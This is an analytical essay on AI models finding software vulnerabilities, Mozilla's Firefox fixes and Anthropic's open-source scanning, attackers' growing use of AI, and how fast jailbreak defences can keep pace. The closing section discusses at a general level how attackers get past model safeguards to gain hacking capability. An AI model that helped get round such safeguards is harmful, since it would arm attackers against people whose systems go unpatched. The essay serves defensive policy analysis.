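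Mozilla fixed 22 security bugs in Firefox 148 after a search with Claude Opus 4.6, and 271 in Firefox 150 after using a newer model, Mythos Preview. It rated 180 of the 271 as high severity. Across all methods, it fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. Two of the bugs Mozilla described in detail were 15 and 20 years old. Most of the serious bugs would not have been enough on their own to let an attacker take over a computer, because the browser has a sandbox and other layers of defence.

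Mozilla also found evidence that structural changes withstand attacks by AI. Outside researchers had escaped the sandbox by altering prototypes, the shared templates that give objects in a web program their behaviour. Instead of fixing each escape separately, Mozilla had made prototypes in the browser's most trusted part unchangeable by default. In the logs, Mozilla saw the AI models try this route many times and fail.

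In *The zero-days are numbered*, Mozilla argues that the industry had so far fought attackers to a draw, but that defenders can now win "decisively". Attackers had an advantage because some bugs were too subtle for automated tools, and a skilled person could spend months looking for just one. If AI can find all the bugs that people can, defenders can find them first. Mozilla says an elite human researcher could have found every bug it has seen from a model, and it believes the number of bugs is finite. But it warns that this could change if AI writes code that people can no longer understand.

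Finding bugs helps only if someone fixes them. More than 100 people contributed code to Mozilla's effort, but many open-source projects depend on a few volunteers. Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. Reviewers checked 1,752 of the flaws that the model had rated high or critical and found that about 91% were real. By 22 May, Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects, which had patched 75, or 14%. Some maintainers asked the company to slow down.

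Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing Update*, called the project a "fantastic PR move", criticised Anthropic for withholding details, and denied that Mythos was better at finding flaws than other models. Mozilla's jump from 22 bugs to 271 is some evidence that Mythos was better, although Mozilla had also improved its methods in the meantime. The shortage of patches is a more serious problem. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reported in November that Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck could count only 217 fixed flaws after seven months. His count must leave out many individual bugs, because Mozilla alone fixed more than 217 in a single version of Firefox. Mozilla groups the bugs it finds internally under a few CVE numbers, so counting CVE numbers gives a much lower total.

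Repair has been difficult elsewhere too. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that the number of flaws disclosed in 2026 passed 100,000 on 13 November, more than double the total for all of 2025. Microsoft's monthly update in July fixed a record 622. In November, systems failed at Microsoft, Apple, the US aviation regulator and the bank JPMorgan Chase within about a week, which suggested that organisations were breaking their systems by rushing to install patches.

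The best evidence on whether this flood has helped attackers comes from *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026), which compares large US technology companies that had early access to Mythos Preview with Chinese and Russian companies that did not. The companies with access more than doubled their disclosures relative to the others and fixed reported flaws as quickly as before. The share of their flaws that attackers exploited within a month of disclosure fell by about two thirds.

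That share fell because companies disclosed more flaws, while the number exploited did not change. If attackers exploit three flaws whether a company discloses 100 or 300, the share drops from 3% to 1%. The result eases Rescorla's old worry that disclosing more flaws would give attackers more to work with, but it does not yet show that attackers are having less success. Companies in China and Russia may also differ from American ones in ways that affected the comparison.

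Attackers have started to use AI as well. In May 2026, Google reported that it had for the first time identified an attacker with a zero-day exploit that it believed AI had helped to develop. The attacker planned to use the exploit widely, and Google thinks it may have prevented this by discovering the flaw. By September, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was measurably changing how fast vulnerabilities were discovered and exploited.

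The early results therefore favour well-staffed defenders, such as browser makers who can ship a repair to most users within weeks. Hospitals and small companies with old equipment may be worse off for several years, since attackers can find flaws in their systems more easily and there may be nobody to fix them. Anthropic expects a similar pattern, with safer software eventually but a dangerous period while flaws are found faster than they are fixed.

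### Timescales drawn from the past

Changes in software defence took years or decades to spread, and AI is advancing too fast for those timescales to be a useful guide to jailbreaks. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, AISI measured the length of the hacking tasks that leading models could complete 80% of the time, with length defined as how long the task takes a human expert. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 its estimate had fallen to 4.7 months, which implies nearly a sixfold increase each year. The models Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends.

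AISI warns against reading too much into these figures. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and its tests do not include defenders who fight back. But even the slower estimate implies that the length of these tasks would grow more than a thousandfold in seven years. If attackers could get past the safeguards on such models for as long as they got past early software mitigations, they would have access to far greater capabilities at the end of that period than at the start. The history of software may still be a reasonable guide to the order of events, with patches and mitigations before redesign, but not to their dates.

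AI should speed up jailbreak defence, but probably less than it has sped up bug-fixing. Mozilla's system works well because a test either triggers a memory error or does not. A developer searching for jailbreaks has to judge whether an answer is dangerous, which automated graders often get wrong. The developer also has no fixed body of code to search, because people can phrase a request in endless ways. OpenAI's long automated search missed weaknesses that AISI's experts later exploited. In hacking, attackers may get clearer feedback than defenders, because they can run an exploit and see whether it works.

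The two histories also affect each other. A hacking jailbreak is valuable only if the model can find unfixed flaws, so every patch that reaches users reduces the harm a jailbreak can do, even if the AI company has not improved its safeguards. Someone who jailbreaks a model and points it at Firefox today should find fewer bugs than they would have before April 2026. Biological misuse has no equivalent of a software update, because nobody can patch the human body in a few weeks.
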